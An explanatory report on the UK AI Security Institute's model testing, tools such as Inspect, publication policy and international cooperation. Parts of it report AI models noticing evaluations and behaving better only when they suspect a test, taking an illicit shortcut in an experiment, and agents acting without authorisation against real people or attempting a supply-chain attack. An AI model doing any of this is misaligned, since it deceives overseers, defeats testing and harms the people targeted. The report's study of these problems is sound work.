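All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In one of the institute's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Testers can therefore infer less from good behaviour because, as Apollo Research (2026) explained, a model that can both deceive people and recognise a test could appear harmless during the test and act differently after release.

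For the *Trends Report*, the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, but in a few cases models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that provides more recent evidence of a change in behaviour. Peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). Peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it "very tentative".

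If the effect is real, it matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspects a test. But a model that doesn't take the shortcut may be honest or may only have recognised the test, and its answers may not show which. Apollo Research argued that outside testers therefore also need to examine a model's internal workings, which requires deeper access.

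## Publishing tools and results and agreeing on standards

Ilott and Leung wanted people outside the institute to do "orders of magnitude more" safety research. They argued that "we can make the science go faster" if that research is easier to do. In November 2024, JJ Allaire, who created the institute's testing software, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the work was being slowed by each organisation writing its own version of the same tests. As a result, Allaire wrote, groups duplicated one another's work, rarely reviewed it and ran fewer tests than they wanted to.

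The institute began publishing its tools in May 2024, when it released Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, under an open-source licence. Inspect was the first AI safety testing platform that a state-backed body had released for wider use, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). On the day of the anniversary article, the institute added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. It now has more than 200 tests.

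In June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, which covers the systems that support its tests. It explains how to isolate untrusted programs, audit researchers' calls to companies' models, and host the largest open-weight models, and it includes code where the institute can share it. AISI suggested that other organisations could use the playbook as a plan for "building their own AISI".

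Some of the best-known independent testers now depend on Inspect. After a three-month trial, Apollo Research dropped its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, has built its testing platform on it. Other governments use it too, though AISI did not name them. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, up from about 50 in November 2024. This adoption is good evidence that the software is useful, but weaker evidence that it speeds up the science, which nobody seems to have measured. Shared tests also need upkeep. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on lessons from running Inspect Evals, concluded that evaluations demand more statistical rigour and coordination than ordinary software projects do.

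### One evaluation from start to finish

The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, includes a small example that tests whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. The evaluation has these stages:

1. **The dataset** is a table of questions and correct answers. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry".
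2. **The solver** is the procedure the model follows. Here Inspect asks the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has it criticise that answer.
3. **The scorer** compares the final answer with the correct one. Because the answer may be long and involved, the example uses a language model to mark it.
4. **The log** stores the run.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers often ask it more than once. Suppose, to take an invented case, that they ask 100 questions five times each. The model gets 60 questions right every time and the other 40 right once in five. By default, Inspect first averages the five scores for each question, which gives 60 questions a score of 1 and 40 a score of 0.2. It then averages across the questions:

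(60 × 1 + 40 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.68

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, depends on how much the 100 question scores vary. Their standard deviation is about 0.39, so the standard error is 0.39/√100, or about 0.039. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 76%. Treating the 500 answers as answers to 500 different questions would give 64% to 72%, which is too narrow because repeating a question reveals little about how the model would handle a new one.

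AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists other ways to combine the five answers. The same model scores 100% if one correct answer in five is enough for full credit, and 60% if all five must be correct. The generous rule suits a test of dangerous knowledge, since an attacker can keep trying, and the strict one suits a test of reliability. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone which rule the testers used.

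Another government can repeat the test with a single command if it has the evaluation file, the questions and access to the same version of the model. According to AISI's *Log Files*, the original log contains the model's name, the settings and the solvers, along with every question, answer and score. If the two governments get very different results, they can compare their logs to find out why. If someone used Inspect's editing function to correct a score, the log also keeps the old score, the editor's name and the reason.

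The second government should expect a similar but not identical score. Canada's AI safety institute gave an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the country's industry department, ISED, published in July 2026. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

### What the institute keeps back

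AISI can make Inspect public while keeping its most sensitive tests secret, because the software works with any set of questions. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would publish "a select portion" of the results and restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. Nine months later, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material".

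In January 2025, TIME criticized the institute for often not disclosing what it had found or whether the companies had acted on its findings. The institute cited security and intellectual property as reasons. The magazine concluded that the institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer.

The security argument is strong for some material. Questions and answers about making weapons would serve as instructions for misuse, as would a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Publishing even a harmless test can ruin it, because developers may train later models on the questions. ISED recommended that testers withhold all of these but otherwise be as open as possible. Testers could share more details with governments and developers than with the public, and could describe how they built a secret question set without publishing it.

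But this argument does not justify silence about what companies did. Reporting that a developer had fixed nine of the ten flaws it was told about would help an attacker little, though it might embarrass the developer. The silence therefore rests largely on the commercial argument, which an institute without legal powers may have to accept to keep its access.

A few outcomes have become public. In a 2026 opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández wrote that the institute found more than a dozen flaws in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were gone before release. She also mistakenly credited the institute with publishing its methods and findings on Inspect, which is a tool for running tests. The institute reports its findings elsewhere.

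The institute has published much more since TIME's article. It had already released reports on two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in late 2024. In December 2025, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government said in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that it was publishing the report to "strengthen transparency". Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report gave aggregated results, which show how fast the field is moving but are less useful for judging one developer.

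In 2026 the institute published separate assessments of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other named models. It also disclosed its own failure in a routine cyber test, during which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it followed up with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which a target is attacked through software it relies on. The institute would not have volunteered this information if it wanted only to protect its reputation. It still doesn't routinely publish what each company did with its findings, so that part of TIME's criticism stands.

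### Results for allies

Peter Kyle added another restriction when he renamed the institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said he had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He then said, "While we can't discuss these results publicly, we will share them with our allies."

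Kyle gave no reason for this. An ally can use a warning about a foreign model without the model's developer or an attacker learning what the testers know. But companies and researchers outside government can't check the finding or act on it.

The institute did not follow this as a general rule. On 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the institute and its American counterpart, now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. CAISI posted detailed results. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in one of ten attempts and got through 17 of its 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a public set of 41 tasks about flaws in Chrome,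 it never managed to run its own code on the target, which the leading models did in 20 tasks on average.

Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days. Outsiders could then run many of the same tests, so secrecy would have protected little. The two institutes also risked less by publishing than they would have with a company whose next model they hoped to see early.

### From a shared baseline to a joint response

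Ilott and Leung thought publishing results would not be enough. They wanted governments to agree first on the scientific evidence, then on "red lines" that models should not cross without precautions, and finally on how to track models approaching those lines and what to do when one crossed them.

Agreement has gone furthest on evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and inspired by the UN's climate science panel, reviews research on AI risks. Governments asked for it at Bletchley, and the institute provides its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in early 2025. According to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026), more than 100 independent experts wrote the second report, published in February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international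 organisations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments a common set of facts to argue from, but it does not commit them to anything. According to a notice in its front matter, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. This independence makes the science more credible but also lets a government welcome the report and ignore its implications.

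### Testing with other governments

The institute's closest partner has been its American counterpart. Under their agreement of April 2024, they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. TIME reported that the version of Claude they tested was better than any earlier model at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the partnership survived a change of president and new names for both institutes. Two months later, the White House temporarily blocked British access, which showed that joint testing of American models still depends on American consent.

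The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024 with the ten members it still has: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In July 2025, the UK, Singapore and Japan led a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, as described in the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

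The institutes face a difficult question about how much to tell one another, since only some of them have frontier developers in their countries. Thurnherr (2025) proposed in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Ilott and Leung had expected the group to discuss how to "measure and mitigate" risks. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was describing its focus as the science of evaluation.

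The network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. The members plan to work on further guidance, particularly on AI agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

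The network has competition even on methods. Granados Hernández listed a Japanese-led G7 project, the EU's AI Act, classified American tests and a UN scientific panel, and warned that companies could face overlapping sets of rules. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up their own institutes outside the network.

### No agreed thresholds

Work on red lines has advanced least. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that, without suitable precautions, frontier models should not have certain abilities, such as helping with chemical and biological weapons or evading human oversight. Six months later, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute was working with others to "flesh out specific thresholds". In January 2025, TIME reported that the institute was still drafting thresholds that could trigger stricter regulation.

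As of late 2026, governments have not announced a specific threshold that they all accept. The institute's account of the network's July meeting does not mention one, and neither do the titles and summaries of its posts up to the end of October. On 30 November, Andy Burnham was still calling for an international agreement.

A usable threshold would have to specify a test, its conditions, a score and the consequence of reaching it. Governments might agree, for instance, that a model needs particular safeguards before release if it completes The Last Ones in half of its attempts, within a fixed limit on computing. The measurements for such a rule exist. By July 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed that attack, the best in seven of ten attempts, but governments had not agreed in advance on what should happen after such a result.

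Settling the methods before the thresholds is reasonable, because a model's score can change with the computing budget and the skill of the testers. Two governments could accept the same threshold and disagree about whether a model had crossed it. The network's guidance should reduce such disputes, but better methods won't settle the political question of whether crossing a threshold should delay a release. A threshold with consequences might have to restrict market access, but Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier" to it.

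In the meantime, companies set their own limits. Sixteen of them promised in Seoul to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Geoffrey Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that during his first days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical details of the wording. The promises were voluntary, and no law has replaced them in Britain. In October 2026, the institute published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them.
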